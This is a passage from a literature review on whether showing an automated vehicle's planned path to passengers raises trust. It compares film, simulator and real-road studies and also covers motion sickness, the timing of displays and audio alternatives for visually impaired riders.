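### The opposite result a year earlier

In a similar experiment, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, found that showing the planned path lowered trust. Their 216 participants watched a drive through a busy inner city, which the researchers had filmed on a phone from the passenger seat. People walked beside the road and crossed in front of the car. The experiment switched three items on and off, which makes eight groups of about 27 people:

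- Detection coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signs yellow.
- Prediction put a circle above each pedestrian or cyclist to mark whether they were likely to cross, and arrows in front of other vehicles.
- Manoeuvre planning put arrows in front of the car to mark its own path.

Trust averaged 3.11 out of 5 with the path and 3.54 without it (p = 0.001). Both standard deviations were 0.99, so the standardised difference is −0.43, a drop larger than the gain in 2023. The averages are probably not mislabelled, because people who saw the path also rated the car lower at recognising signs and at predicting what pedestrians and other vehicles would do.

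Displaying detection or prediction information did not significantly change trust either, and prediction made several ratings worse. With prediction displayed, participants rated the mental effort of following the drive at 12.40 out of 20, compared with 9.89 without it, and visual clutter at 4.16 out of 7, compared with 2.53. They also thought the car was worse at recognising pedestrians. Colley and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that people had initially trusted the car too much.

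One possible reason the same kind of display raised trust in one experiment and lowered it in another is the quality of the path. In 2022 the researchers drew the path by hand with video-editing software, and it did not make the car's next action significantly clearer. A path that doesn't help people predict what the car will do gives them little reason to trust the car more.

The street may also have affected the results, because an arrow pointing down a road that people are crossing can look like a plan to drive at them. The 2023 film seems to have shown a calmer street, as one participant said a proper evaluation would need heavy traffic and "things darting out in front".

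Another possibility is that seeing only the path makes people wonder why the car chose it. In a 2022 study, people who saw the path without detected objects were less sure of the reasons for the car's behaviour, while people who saw both were more sure. If so, showing the path works best alongside evidence that the car has detected what is in its way.

The participants differed too. In 2022 their average age was 26 and about three quarters were women, while in 2023 their average age was 36 and the sexes were nearly balanced. Since all of this changed at once, comparing the two experiments has the same flaw as comparing a bundled display with none.

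The precision-weighted average of the two results is a standardised difference of about −0.04, which is practically zero. The results differ by more than chance would easily explain, so this average isn't a useful estimate for any particular display. It does show that the case for displaying the path depends heavily on which experiment one reads.

The 2023 paper describes the design of the 2022 study without mentioning that the path lowered trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2022 study as finding the opposite, that the path increased trust. Its own experiment can't isolate the path's effect on trust, because an algorithm adjusted 16 display settings together and only three of them concerned the car's path.

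### Repeating the experiment, and asking people for difficult scenes

Jansen, Colley and colleagues describe the 2022 result correctly in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (2024) and then repeat part of that experiment. They built a website, EDULICIT, that could play the original films and add graphics to new ones.

In their first study, 76 people watched two of the 2022 films, one with no graphics and one showing detection, prediction and the planned path together. Trust was 3.07 without the graphics and 3.22 with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.48). The graphics raised mental effort from 9.54 to 12.03 out of 20 and visual clutter from 1.95 to 3.99 out of 7.

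Jansen and colleagues conclude that they replicated almost all of the earlier results. For trust, this means only that the full bundle again made no clear difference. They never showed the path by itself, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that the path lowers trust. Participants rated their wish for more information about the car's future path at 5.17 out of 7 without graphics, and still at 4.53 with the path and everything else on the screen.

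The second study examined which scenes people expect to be difficult for an automated car. Twenty-two people, half of them college students, uploaded a video of such a scene. Software then marked the objects it detected and predicted which pedestrians would cross. It left out the car's own path because no publicly available program could calculate one from a single camera.

One of the researchers who classified the videos found pedestrians in 15 of them and intersections in nine. Only one showed rain and only one was shot after dark, though this may reflect when people like to film more than what worries them. People were also asked where a car would struggle, which isn't quite the same as where a passenger would want a display. Still, they mostly chose crowded streets, which are more like the 2022 film, where showing the path lowered trust, than the 2023 film, where it raised trust.

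The second study also tests added information without a path, on a small scale. The graphics raised participants' ratings of their own situation awareness from 16.36 to 20.32, but trust barely changed, from 3.11 to 3.09 (p = 0.82). The graphics marked people in a shop window as pedestrians and rubbish containers as cars, and some participants were shocked by the number of false detections. Added information is unlikely to raise passengers' trust in a car if it shows them the car's mistakes.

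### Displays that raise trust without a path

Information that makes the car look competent may do better. Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), put 30 people in a parked Volkswagen in a garage and projected films of city driving onto the wall in front. Everyone took three rides of seven minutes, each with a different image floating above the bonnet:

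- A miniature world showed a tidy 3D model of the road, the car and its surroundings, with symbols for nearby objects, traffic lights and danger.
- A cartoon chauffeur reacted to the same events by looking at them, and switched on the indicator before a turn.
- The baseline showed only the car's indicators.

All three signalled turns for the same length of time, so knowing the next turn can't explain any difference between them. None of them drew the planned path.

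On a scale from 0 to 4, trust averaged 2.9 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the indicators. Participants gave these ratings straight after each ride, and the differences were not significant. They became significant only at the end, when participants rated all three displays side by side. By then participants knew the alternatives and may have been rating which display they liked best. Perceived safety is better evidence, because the miniature world beat the indicators by 3.0 to 2.4 even straight after each ride.

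The miniature world and the chauffeur responded to the same events, but participants preferred the miniature world by 18 to 6. Haeuslschmid and colleagues suggest that it conveyed more competence. It also showed more of the surroundings, so the effect of the display's form is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of information. Some participants, however, said they felt safer with no visualisation.

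In *AR4CAD*, Müller, Colley and colleagues (2022) tested augmented-reality displays in a simulator with 18 people. They report that trust depended heavily on showing driving decisions and other road users, and less on information about particular locations. This fits the idea that a car's planned actions matter to passengers, but it suggests that showing other road users matters similarly.

### The path's share of the gain

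The studies used different scales, so the table shows each change in trust as a share of the scale's full range.

| Study | What the display added | Change in trust | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, 2021 | Hazards or their direction, usually with the reason for braking | +1.61 to +1.89 on 1 to 7 | +27% to +32% |
| Ma and colleagues | Signs and detected objects | +0.4 on 20 to 140 | +0.3% |
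| Ma and colleagues | Signs, detected objects and next action | +13.4 on 20 to 140 | +11% |
| Haeuslschmid and colleagues | Miniature world instead of indicators | +0.5 on 0 to 4 | +13% |
| Jansen and colleagues, first study | Detection, prediction and own path | +0.15 on 1 to 5 | +4% |
| Jansen and colleagues, second study | Detection and prediction | −0.02 on 1 to 5 | −0.5% |
| Colley and colleagues, 2023 | Own path alone | +0.30 on 1 to 5 | +8% |
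| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | Own path alone | −0.43 on 1 to 5 | −11% |

Going by the favourable 2023 result, showing the path alone raises trust by about a quarter of the largest gain from a bundled display. The comparison is loose because the 2021 study's procedure probably widened the gap. Even so, most of that gain must come from something other than the path. The reason for braking and the confirmation that the car had detected the child are more likely sources, since those rides included many emergencies.

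The evidence also doesn't support the idea that any added information raises trust. Trust did not rise significantly when displays coloured detected objects, showed predictions for pedestrians or drew the paths of other vehicles. The best available estimate for showing a path computed by a real planner, on fairly quiet roads, is a standardised gain in trust of about 0.3. On crowded streets, the only experiment to isolate the path's effect found that showing it lowered trust.

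## Does the effect hold in real vehicles and over repeated rides?

Almost all participants in the experiments described so far saw a film or a simulation, and most did so only once. The evidence for an effect is weaker in moving vehicles. The first study to compare showing the planned path with hiding it in a working driverless taxi found no significant effect on trust, although it was too small to rule out a modest one.

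### What a film or simulator leaves out

Someone watching a film of a drive isn't vulnerable in the way trust requires. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because passengers at real risk might value a displayed plan more, or they might watch the road and ignore the screen.

A film also leaves out the motion that passengers feel in a real vehicle. That motion makes some of a display's warning redundant, but it can also make people sick, so passengers might welcome a display just because it helps them brace for turns.

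The third gap is familiarity. Participants in a ten-minute session are novices, unlike people who take the same robotaxi to work every day and already know how it behaves at a roundabout on their route.

Flohr (2023) relies heavily on video simulators in the doctoral thesis *Context Based Prototyping of HMIs for AVs*, and accepts that their results may not carry over to real rides. One compromise is a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden driver controls the car on a real road. Xie, Wang and He (2025) object in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort* that this method also lacks real risk and realistic motion. Their objection is only partly fair, because the car moves and can crash like any other, although it lacks a machine's driving style.

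### A driverless taxi with its screen covered

Xie, Wang and He avoided the problem by using a fully driverless taxi service that already operated commercially in Guangzhou. A headrest screen normally shows passengers the continually updated planned path, along with the vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, lane markings and cones that the car has detected. The researchers made a cover that hid all this.

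Their 16 participants were 22.7 years old on average, and none had ridden in an automated vehicle before. Each took the same 15-kilometre loop through city traffic twice, at least three days apart, once with the cover on and once with it off. Half had the cover on for their first ride. A ride lasted about 30 minutes and included traffic lights and, when necessary, lane changes to overtake slow traffic.

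Before and after each ride, participants rated six statements about trust and two about transparency, all on seven-point scales. The display had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.3) or on perceived transparency (p = 0.6).

Those two p-values come from comparing all ratings from the covered and uncovered rides, including those participants gave before the ride began, when the display could not yet have had any effect. It is more informative to compare how much ratings rose during the rides, and they did not rise significantly more with the display either (p = 0.3 for trust and 0.2 for transparency).

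The ride itself made a clearer difference. Trust rose by 0.55 points over the first ride (plausible range 0.23 to 0.88). Perceived transparency rose by 1.46 points from before a ride to after it, averaged over rides with and without the display.

### How much can 16 riders show?

The study by Xie and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that operators may treat the display as optional as far as trust and perceived transparency are concerned.

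Comparing each person's two rides removes differences between people, which makes an effect easier to detect. But with 16 people, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about three quarters of the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two rides. Showing the path in the 2023 film experiment produced a standardised difference of about 0.3. That figure is based on a different kind of variation, so the comparison is rough, but a study of 16 people would miss a paired difference of 0.3 about four times in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require around 90 riders.

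Working backwards from the published test implies that the rise in trust differed between the two kinds of ride by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, give or take half a standard deviation. Xie and colleagues don't report the averages, so readers can't tell which kind of ride had the larger rise. If it was the ride with the display, the display's true effect could be anything from a small loss of trust to a large gain.

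The participants also had little reason to look at the path, which was at the edge of the screen. During each ride they watched documentaries about food and history, and their pay depended partly on how well they answered questions about them afterwards. An experimenter sat next to them and reminded them to watch the documentaries if their attention wandered. They answered 75% of the questions correctly both with and without the path display, which suggests that it didn't distract them much.

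This isn't unrealistic, because many taxi passengers look at their phones. It does limit the conclusion to passengers who are busy with something else.

The cover hid the detected traffic as well as the planned path, so the study can't separate their effects. Xie and colleagues add that young, educated riders may have understood the technology well from the start, and that every ride went smoothly, so there was little that needed explaining.

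A larger study supports the idea that busy passengers benefit little from a display. In *Rearward Seating Orientation Decreases Trust and Increases Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rottmann, Waldmann and colleagues (2025) analysed the rides of 46 people in a van on a German test track. A robot worked the steering wheel and pedals to follow a route the researchers had recorded, while a safety driver watched. Each person played a word game during six rides, three facing forwards and three backwards. The screen was off, showed a camera view of the road, or showed that view with arrows for the next manoeuvre. Some participants also saw boxes around the road users the software had detected.

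Neither the arrows nor the boxes affected trust. The arrows didn't even improve participants' ratings of how well they could anticipate the van's manoeuvres. This may be because participants rarely looked at the screens. Eye-tracking glasses recorded them doing so for an average of 3.6% of the journey, or about 12 seconds.

This null result is more convincing than the one from Guangzhou because the study did detect a small effect of seating. Trust averaged 4.88 out of 7 facing forwards and 4.71 facing backwards (p = 0.006), so a display effect of similar size would have had a fair chance of being detected. The van also braked hard for a cyclist, a pedestrian and a stuffed boar that a hidden helper pulled across the road on a rope. If displays matter most in emergencies, as some simulator results suggested, they should have affected trust here. But the arrows marked only the next manoeuvre,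 so the study is weaker evidence about displays that show a detailed path.

### Real vehicles in which a display seemed to help

In *The influence of system transparency on trust*, Oliveira, Burns and colleagues (2020) had 25 people ride in a slow driverless pod in an indoor arena. They compared four interfaces, from a simple journey tracker to a windscreen-wide augmented-reality display that marked hazards and the pod's planned path. Participants clearly preferred the augmented-reality windscreen and an animated picture of the surroundings, and they trusted the pod significantly more with these displays than they had before the trial.

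Some of that gain probably came from the ride itself, as in Guangzhou. Some participants also questioned whether they would want to see so much information all the time.

*Evaluating How Interfaces Influence the User Interaction with Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Oliveira, Luton and colleagues, 2018), an earlier pod study by the same group, suggests that new screens do not automatically raise trust. Twenty employees of a carmaker each took three five-minute rides in which different combinations of phone, tablet and overhead screen showed a map, the pod's position and the expected arrival time. Trust was above 60 on a scale from 12 to 84 with every combination, and the differences were far from significant (p = 0.676). None of the combinations showed the pod's trajectory over the next few seconds.

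Two studies on real roads found benefits from showing what the vehicle had detected. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) showed passengers mixed-reality graphics in actual vehicles. They varied whether the graphics showed what the vehicle perceived, what it was attending to, or both, and whether they appeared constantly or only in risky moments. Showing what the vehicle perceived improved trust, perceived safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort. In the film experiments, by contrast, marking detected objects generally did little for trust.

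In Flohr's study, 30 people rode through a city in an electric minivan with a hidden driver. A curtain closed off the front of the vehicle, and a 43-inch television in front of the passengers showed a live view of the road. The view had either no added information, a bar counting the objects the software had detected, or graphics over the objects themselves. The added information, especially the graphics, made the system easier to understand and more enjoyable to use. Some passengers found it distracting or annoying, and many missed ordinary travel information such as the arrival time.

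Barra, Flohr and Wallach (2025) describe the results more strongly in *Prototyping for autonomous driving*, an article for the design company that ran the study. They write that the feedback significantly improved acceptance and that participants credited the graphics with improving trust. The thesis's summary of the results mentions understanding and enjoyment but not a measured gain in trust. The article also reports that 73% of participants believed the van was driving itself, so about a quarter probably judged the display while knowing or suspecting that a person was driving.

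| Study | Vehicle | What the display showed | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Driverless taxi in city traffic | Planned path and detected traffic | No significant effect |
| Rottmann and colleagues | Robot-driven van on a test track | Next manoeuvre, detected road users | No significant effect |
| Oliveira and colleagues, 2020 | Slow pod in an indoor arena | Planned path and hazards | Higher than before the trial |
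| Kim and colleagues | Real vehicles on the road | What the vehicle perceived | Higher |
| Flohr | Minivan with a hidden driver in a city | Detected objects | Participants credited it with improving trust |

The two studies that gave passengers an absorbing task were the only ones that found no effect. Flohr's passengers, by contrast, could see the road ahead only on the television and were given the cover story that they were testing a new kind of windscreen, so they could hardly ignore the screen. Attention may well explain much of the difference in results, though the vehicles and displays also differed.

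None of the favourable results isolates the effect of showing the planned path. The pod's display showed the path together with hazards, and the road studies by Kim and colleagues and by Flohr concerned what the vehicle had detected. Colley and colleagues (2026) cite both road studies as confirming the importance of showing detected objects and the planned trajectory, but the studies support this only for detected objects.

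### Could the plan reduce motion sickness?

People tend to feel sick when the motion they feel doesn't match the motion they expect. Drivers rarely feel sick, probably because they know what the car is about to do. Passengers have less warning, especially if they are reading or watching a video. Displaying the car's planned path might give them some of that warning.

Xie and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which lights, sounds or vibrations before a turn, a lane change or braking reduced motion sickness. In some of the road experiments, a strip of lights signalled a lane change one to three seconds ahead. But the researchers had fixed the manoeuvres in advance, so the signal was always right. A robotaxi revises its plan as traffic changes, so passengers may get a cue for a lane change that never happens.

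Xie and colleagues chose people who were prone to motion sickness, which gave the display a good chance to help. The median score on a sickness questionnaire rose from 3.1 to 9.7 on rides without the display and from 2.4 to 5.6 on rides with it, but the difference between the two increases was not significant (p = 0.4). Participants also rated their sickness aloud every minute, and those ratings showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.9).

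A direct comparison found no significant difference in stomach symptoms with and without the display. Xie and colleagues still see a hint of a benefit because symptoms increased significantly without the display (p = 0.01) but not with it (p = 0.10). This is weak evidence, since one result can be significant and the other not even if the display has no effect.

The display may have shown the wrong information. The path showed upcoming turns and lane changes but not how hard the car would brake or accelerate, and the taxi rarely moved sideways abruptly. Xie and colleagues suggest colouring the path to show acceleration, or adding sounds or vibration, which passengers can notice while watching a film.

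Rottmann and colleagues found no effect of their display on sickness either, although five of the 51 people who started their study felt too ill to finish. In the 2020 pod study, some participants felt sick when they saw the more engaging displays. So a display that passengers have to watch to anticipate the motion could cause some of the sickness it is meant to prevent.

### Three days with a fixed or changing display

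The 2026 study by Colley and colleagues offers some evidence on whether a display appeals to people only because it is new. Over three days, 74 people in the United States took simulated rides on their own computers. One group never had a display. The others ended the first day with a design made by experts, by the participants themselves, or by an algorithm that learned from their ratings. The researchers then randomly assigned each person's design to stay fixed or keep adapting once a day. The display of the car's path was only one of the features that could change.

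Over the three days, ratings of the design's usefulness and looks fell when it stayed fixed but rose when it kept adapting, from 5.9 to 6.6 out of 7 for usefulness and from 5.8 to 6.2 for looks. These trends differed significantly. A fixed display that people rate highly in a single session may therefore lose some of its appeal within days.

The result for trust is less clear. With an adapting design, trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. Averaged over all three days, trust was significantly higher with adaptation than without, but that average includes the first day, before the two groups were treated differently. The analysis also seems to count people who never had a display among those without adaptation, which may have widened the gap. Comparing how trust changed over time is a better test, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. The study therefore shows that people came to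 like a fixed display less, but not that their trust fell.

Colley and colleagues attribute the success of the adapting designs to a better fit with each person's preferences. But the designs may also have succeeded because a display that changes every day stays new, or because people who see it change after they rate it feel listened to. A group whose display changed at random would help separate these explanations.

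Some of the improvement came from practice. Mental effort fell between the first and second days whether or not the design adapted, and then levelled off. Each person took only one three-minute ride on each of the second and third days, so the study shows how people react to a display during their first few rides, not after months of commuting.

### Riding in the car or reading its display

So far, experience with the vehicle looks like a more dependable source of trust than seeing its planned path. Trust rose by 0.55 points on the first taxi ride, or 9% of the scale's range. Showing the path raised trust by about the same amount, 8%, in the more favourable of the two film experiments, but the display had no significant effect in the taxi.

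The figure of 0.55 may be somewhat inflated. Before the ride, participants rated statements such as "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Someone can make a cautious prediction and then report a pleasant ride without any deeper change in attitude. The start of the second ride is a better comparison because participants answered the same forward-looking questions as at the start of the first. Their trust was then 0.38 points higher than at the start of the first ride, so most of the gain had lasted at least three days. The second ride added about 0.2 points, which was not significant.

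No group answered the questions twice without riding, so answering twice may account for part of the 0.38. But other road studies found a similar effect. *Entwicklung und Validierung eines Anzeigekonzeptes für den Erstkontakt mit vollautomatisiertem Fahren* (Gauer, 2022), a German thesis on people's first contact with fully automated driving, reports three road studies with a hidden driver. The first ride raised trust and comfort and made the experience less eerie. In a later road study, Gauer added a display and concluded that errors in it can make trust stagnate, so a poor display may hold back trust that would otherwise grow with the ride.

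The large rise in perceived transparency suggests how experience does this. The two statements on that scale were about whether participants could predict the taxi's behaviour, which a displayed plan is supposed to help with. Participants became much more confident that they could, whether or not the screen was covered. They had apparently learned how the car drives from feeling it brake, wait and change lanes for half an hour, even with a documentary on. If so, a displayed path is most useful in the first few minutes, which is also when most experiments measure its effect.

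However, experience teaches passengers only about manoeuvres they have already been through, and they can learn very little about rare failures from a smooth half-hour. If a car made a serious mistake on one ride in a thousand, 999 out of 1,000 first-time passengers would see nothing wrong. A displayed plan shows the manoeuvre that is about to happen, so it could in principle warn a passenger about a situation that no earlier ride had included. The Guangzhou rides could not test this, because nothing went wrong on any of them.

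## When and for whom is showing the plan worth the attention it takes?

A displayed plan can only warn a passenger who looks at it, and for most of a ride there is nothing to warn about, so its value depends on the situation and the passenger. Passengers want information mainly in complicated or puzzling traffic, and those who distrust the car want more of it. Few researchers studying this question tested the planned path by itself, so most of the evidence is about information in general.

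### What a display costs

The drawbacks depend on how the vehicle presents its plan. A screen draws the eyes away from the road or a book. A line on the windscreen lets people keep looking ahead but covers part of their view. A voice interrupts even passengers who have decided not to look. Moving graphics can also distract people who aren't looking directly at them, because peripheral vision is especially sensitive to motion.

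A supervising driver who glances at a screen at the wrong moment may miss a hazard, while a passenger in a level 4 car loses some concentration at worst. *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) summarises an earlier experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which people drove worse when spoken messages told them what the car was doing and better when the messages told them why. Giving both kinds of information produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. A driver's dislike of a display is therefore weak evidence that it is bad for safety.

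Information can also worry people about things they would not have noticed. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator and played them spoken explanations of the car's actions. Some explanations were too vague to reveal any of the car's mistakes in identifying road users, while others were detailed enough to expose some of them. Anxiety rose when the detailed explanations revealed errors. Such errors may be as harmless as mistaking a van for a bus, but a passenger can't easily tell a harmless error from a dangerous one. Still, people felt no safer with the vague explanations than with detailed ones that exposed only a few errors.

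### Which situations make people want information

*Evaluating feedback requirements for trust calibration in automated vehicles* (Wintersberger, Janotta and colleagues, 2021) describes 56 interviews in which participants wanted more feedback in situations where their trust was low. This result first appeared in *Explainable Automation* (2020). Participants watched videos of an automated drive from the passenger's point of view, rated their trust in the car and chose what an augmented-reality display should mark for them to feel safe and understand what the car was doing.

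People were choosing items for an imaginary display, so they may have asked for more than they would tolerate on a real windscreen. The items were also things in the surroundings, not the car's own path. The evidence on intentions comes from the other experiment in the 2021 article, in which 21 people rode in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They asked for feedback about the car's status and intentions, and preferred to see it rather than hear or feel it.

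People also want information when the car's behaviour puzzles them. In *I'd like an Explanation for That!* (Wiegand, Eiband and colleagues, 2020), 26 people thought aloud about such behaviour. These moments may become more common. Wiegand points out in her dissertation that a connected car can act on information from roadside equipment or the cloud, which leaves the driver with no visible reason for the manoeuvre.

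In a 2019 experiment by Wiegand and colleagues, sixteen people sat in a simulator and counted the people in a video while the car drove. In one scene, the car stopped at a green light because it had received a warning that an emergency vehicle might cross. In another, it slowed down in a forest because a deer was standing behind a tree. Participants then saw a picture with nine kinds of information, including the car's own next movement, and removed whatever they did not need to understand the situation. Detected objects and their predicted movement mattered most.

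A planned path doesn't show the reason for a manoeuvre, so a line ending at the green light would not have explained why the car stopped. Showing the path may therefore help least when people most want an explanation. The experiment probably exaggerates this weakness, though, because participants saw the picture after the car had reacted, when its next movement no longer mattered much.

### Does more information suit everyone?

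Hartwich and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who trust automated cars less need more information. Fifty first-time passengers, 35 of them women and none older than 38, rated beforehand how far they would trust such a car to drive safely, from 0 to 100. The researchers split them at the median of 65 into a lower-trust group of 24 and a higher-trust group of 26. Everyone then took the same seven-kilometre simulated ride three times, with a different screen each time:

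- The baseline screen showed only a speedometer.
- The permanent display showed the surrounding traffic, traffic lights and the next manoeuvre, with a countdown, for the whole ride.
- The adaptive display normally showed only basic status, such as speed and the distance left. It added the full information in nine complicated situations, from ten seconds beforehand, which came to 26% of the ride.

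Both displays raised trust compared with the speedometer, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.659). Neither display raised trust significantly more in one group than in the other.

Participants also held a lever and pressed it harder the less comfortable they felt. Discomfort peaked at junctions and around other road users, and was close to zero elsewhere whatever the screen showed. Both displays reduced discomfort by similar amounts, which makes sense because they were identical in the nine complicated situations. During the other three quarters of the ride, the permanent display gave passengers more information without measurably increasing their comfort.

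The evidence for tailoring displays to people comes from the questionnaires after each ride. The higher-trust group tended to feel safest and most comfortable with the adaptive display, and the lower-trust group with the permanent one. The groups' ratings followed significantly different patterns across the three rides for safety (p = 0.042), comfort (p = 0.025) and understanding (p = 0.010). But one of those rides had no display, and the lower-trust group gained much more from having any display at all. That alone could explain the different patterns, even if neither group preferred one display to the other.

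Ratings of the displays themselves are a better test because they exclude the ride with the speedometer. The lower-trust group found the permanent display more attractive than the higher-trust group did, and the adaptive one less attractive (p = 0.025). Both groups still preferred the adaptive display. Hartwich and colleagues are right that permanent information doesn't suit everyone, but they have less evidence that lower-trust passengers need it.

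Passengers had nothing else to do on these rides, so the experiment may understate how distracting a permanent display is. Some participants expected to need less information after using such a car for longer.

### Passengers who cannot see the display

For a blind passenger, a path drawn on the windscreen provides no transparency at all. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, studied what sound can do instead. Their 35 participants, 12 of them blind or visually impaired, each played three six-minute videos of the same automated drive at home. The dashboard stayed the same, with large icons and strong contrast, while the amount of audio changed:

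- The low level had only sounds for safety-relevant events.
- The medium level added sounds for manoeuvres, and a voice that gave route updates and explained delays such as a road closure.
- The high level also had the voice describe landmarks and the surroundings at the destination.

Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 at the low level, 3.97 at the medium and 3.94 at the high. Scores for understanding rose from 12.2 at the low level to 15.8 at the high. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that the understanding scale is known to be affected by the amount of information alone, so the trust result is more convincing. Neither gain differed significantly between sighted and visually impaired participants.

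The low level may have been a very weak comparison. Colley and colleagues say in one place that it included warning signals, but in their list of announcements the sound for a sudden stop for pedestrians belongs to the medium level. If the list is right, a blind participant at the low level heard little beyond the start and the stops, and almost any audio would improve on that.

Adding information beyond the medium level did not help, and visually impaired participants rated the high level as less practical than the medium one. One of them wanted to switch off the sightseeing commentary, while another, who was blind, wanted more information, including the current speed and how much of the journey was complete. Only three of the 12 described themselves as blind, so the averages are weak evidence about people who depend entirely on sound.

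It would be better to judge a car's transparency by what the passenger can work out. Researchers usually treat it as something the car displays, but one passenger can learn a great deal from an accurately drawn path while another learns nothing. This also matters for passengers who rely on speech, because they can't be given the whole plan all the time. A screen can redraw a path many times a second, but spoken announcements have to name a particular manoeuvre at a particular moment, so somebody must decide what to leave out.

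Timing also matters. The manoeuvre sounds came two seconds ahead, and one visually impaired participant wanted them earlier. A sighted participant said that announcements made them more anxious, because they would worry that the car had missed a pedestrian if no sound came promptly when one appeared.

### When should a car speak?

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared an assistant that spoke at every event with a selective one that, at each event, spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing. The researchers fixed the selective assistant's choices in advance. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode as passengers in virtual reality. They either watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video on the phone. Each table cell gives the score for the assistant that always spoke, then the score for the selective one, both on seven-point scales.

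| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 | 4.66, 4.46 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 | 4.37, 4.61 |
| Emergency vehicle | Counting task | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 | 6.05, 6.07 |
| Later arrival time | Counting task | Waited | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 | 4.17, 5.20 |
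| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 | 4.05, 5.00 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 | 3.68, 5.20 |

Delaying the message made it less intrusive and more appropriate, without significantly reducing its usefulness. Silence was always less intrusive, but participants considered it clearly more appropriate only for the slight slowdown. When a pedestrian crossed in plain view, many still valued hearing that the car had detected the pedestrian. Several suggested a short acknowledgement, with any details left for later.

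For the emergency vehicle, both assistants played the same message at the same moment, yet participants rated the selective one as slightly more of an interruption. That gap gives a rough idea of the noise in these ratings. The other differences in interruption are two to four times as large, so they are unlikely to be noise of this kind.

Average trust was nearly identical, at 4.95 for the assistant that always spoke and 4.96 for the selective one, though the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about half a point either way. But the more people trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective assistant compared with the one that always spoke (r = 0.79, a strong correlation). People with little trust wanted the car to keep confirming what it had detected.

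This seems to conflict with the 2021 simulator experiment, where even the lower-trust group found the adaptive display more attractive. But that display was reduced to basic status only on easy stretches, whereas the selective assistant gave no notification when a pedestrian stepped into the road. Distrustful passengers may accept less information on an empty road, provided the car still reports possible hazards.

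Information about the planned path goes out of date within seconds, so a car designed to avoid interrupting passengers has to show it on time and quietly, or leave it out. An update about the arrival time can wait 20 seconds, but the same delay would make a lane-change message useless because the passenger would already have felt the car move.

### Always, on request, or only before a surprise

None of these researchers compared all three ways of scheduling the display, so the case for each has to be pieced together.

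Showing the plan all the time has a great practical advantage because the car doesn't have to predict what will surprise the passenger. Someone who looks up from a phone can see at once what is about to happen. On a small screen, the display probably takes little attention, since the busy passengers on the German test track hardly looked at theirs. On a windscreen it takes more, because the graphics lie over the road. There is reasonable evidence that a permanent display raises trust, but Hartwich and colleagues found no sign that it raises trust more than one that appears about a quarter of the time.

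Showing the car's planned path on request would suit people's differing tastes, and participants in both 2026 studies asked for settings of this kind. *EMMI* (Oetermann, Dautzenberg and colleagues, 2022), the plan for a German research project, cites work in which people trusted automation more when they could overrule it, even if they never did. Being able to call up the car's plan might reassure people in a similar way, but that is a guess. The weakness of showing the plan only on request is that a passenger who doesn't expect the car to brake has no reason to ask. By the time they do, the car has already braked and they want an explanation instead.

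The third policy, showing the plan only before unexpected manoeuvres, has the best support among passengers. In the study by Hartwich and colleagues, discomfort was concentrated in complicated situations, and the adaptive display reduced it about as well as the permanent one. But the researchers chose those situations in advance, on a track they had built, and chose complicated ones rather than unexpected ones, such as a junction, which is complicated even when the car behaves as expected. A sudden stop on an empty road is alarming even though the situation is simple. People who filmed scenes they thought would be hard for an automated car mostly chose crowded streets, so a car could use the number of pedestrians as a rough trigger for showing its plan.

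The selective policy is much riskier for a driver who has to supervise. If the car mistakes a parked van for the end of a queue, it treats waiting as an ordinary manoeuvre and the display stays off. The car often most needs correcting in situations it has misread, and it cannot be relied on to flag them. A passenger who can't intervene loses little under the selective policy, and could reasonably have a display that appears in complicated traffic, with a setting to keep it on. A supervising driver needs the plan in view throughout, in a form that takes as little attention as possible.

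## In what ways can an intended manoeuvre be shown?

Designers have to decide what to show of a planned manoeuvre, where to show it, which sense to use and how far ahead the display should reach. The choices depend partly on the user. A supervising driver needs to check the car's plan at a glance, while a passenger who is reading may only want a hint that the car is about to brake. The choices also depend on one another. Drawing the path as a ribbon that seems to lie on the road requires a windshield display that can align graphics accurately with the road, and a spoken message can announce a lane change but can't describe the exact curve.

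### Path, arrow, stopping line or words

Take the parked van again, with room for only one car to pass and another car approaching.

| Content | What the person sees or hears at the van | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous path | A line that curves round the van or ends behind it | Exact position and direction | Timing, unless length or colour also conveys speed |
| Lane-wide carpet | The strip of road the car will occupy | Whether the car will fit | More of the road surface disappears under graphics |
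| Arrow or icon | An arrow pointing left | Very quick to read | When the car will move and how close it will pass |
| Stopping line | A bar across the road behind the van | Where the car will come to rest | What it will do afterwards |
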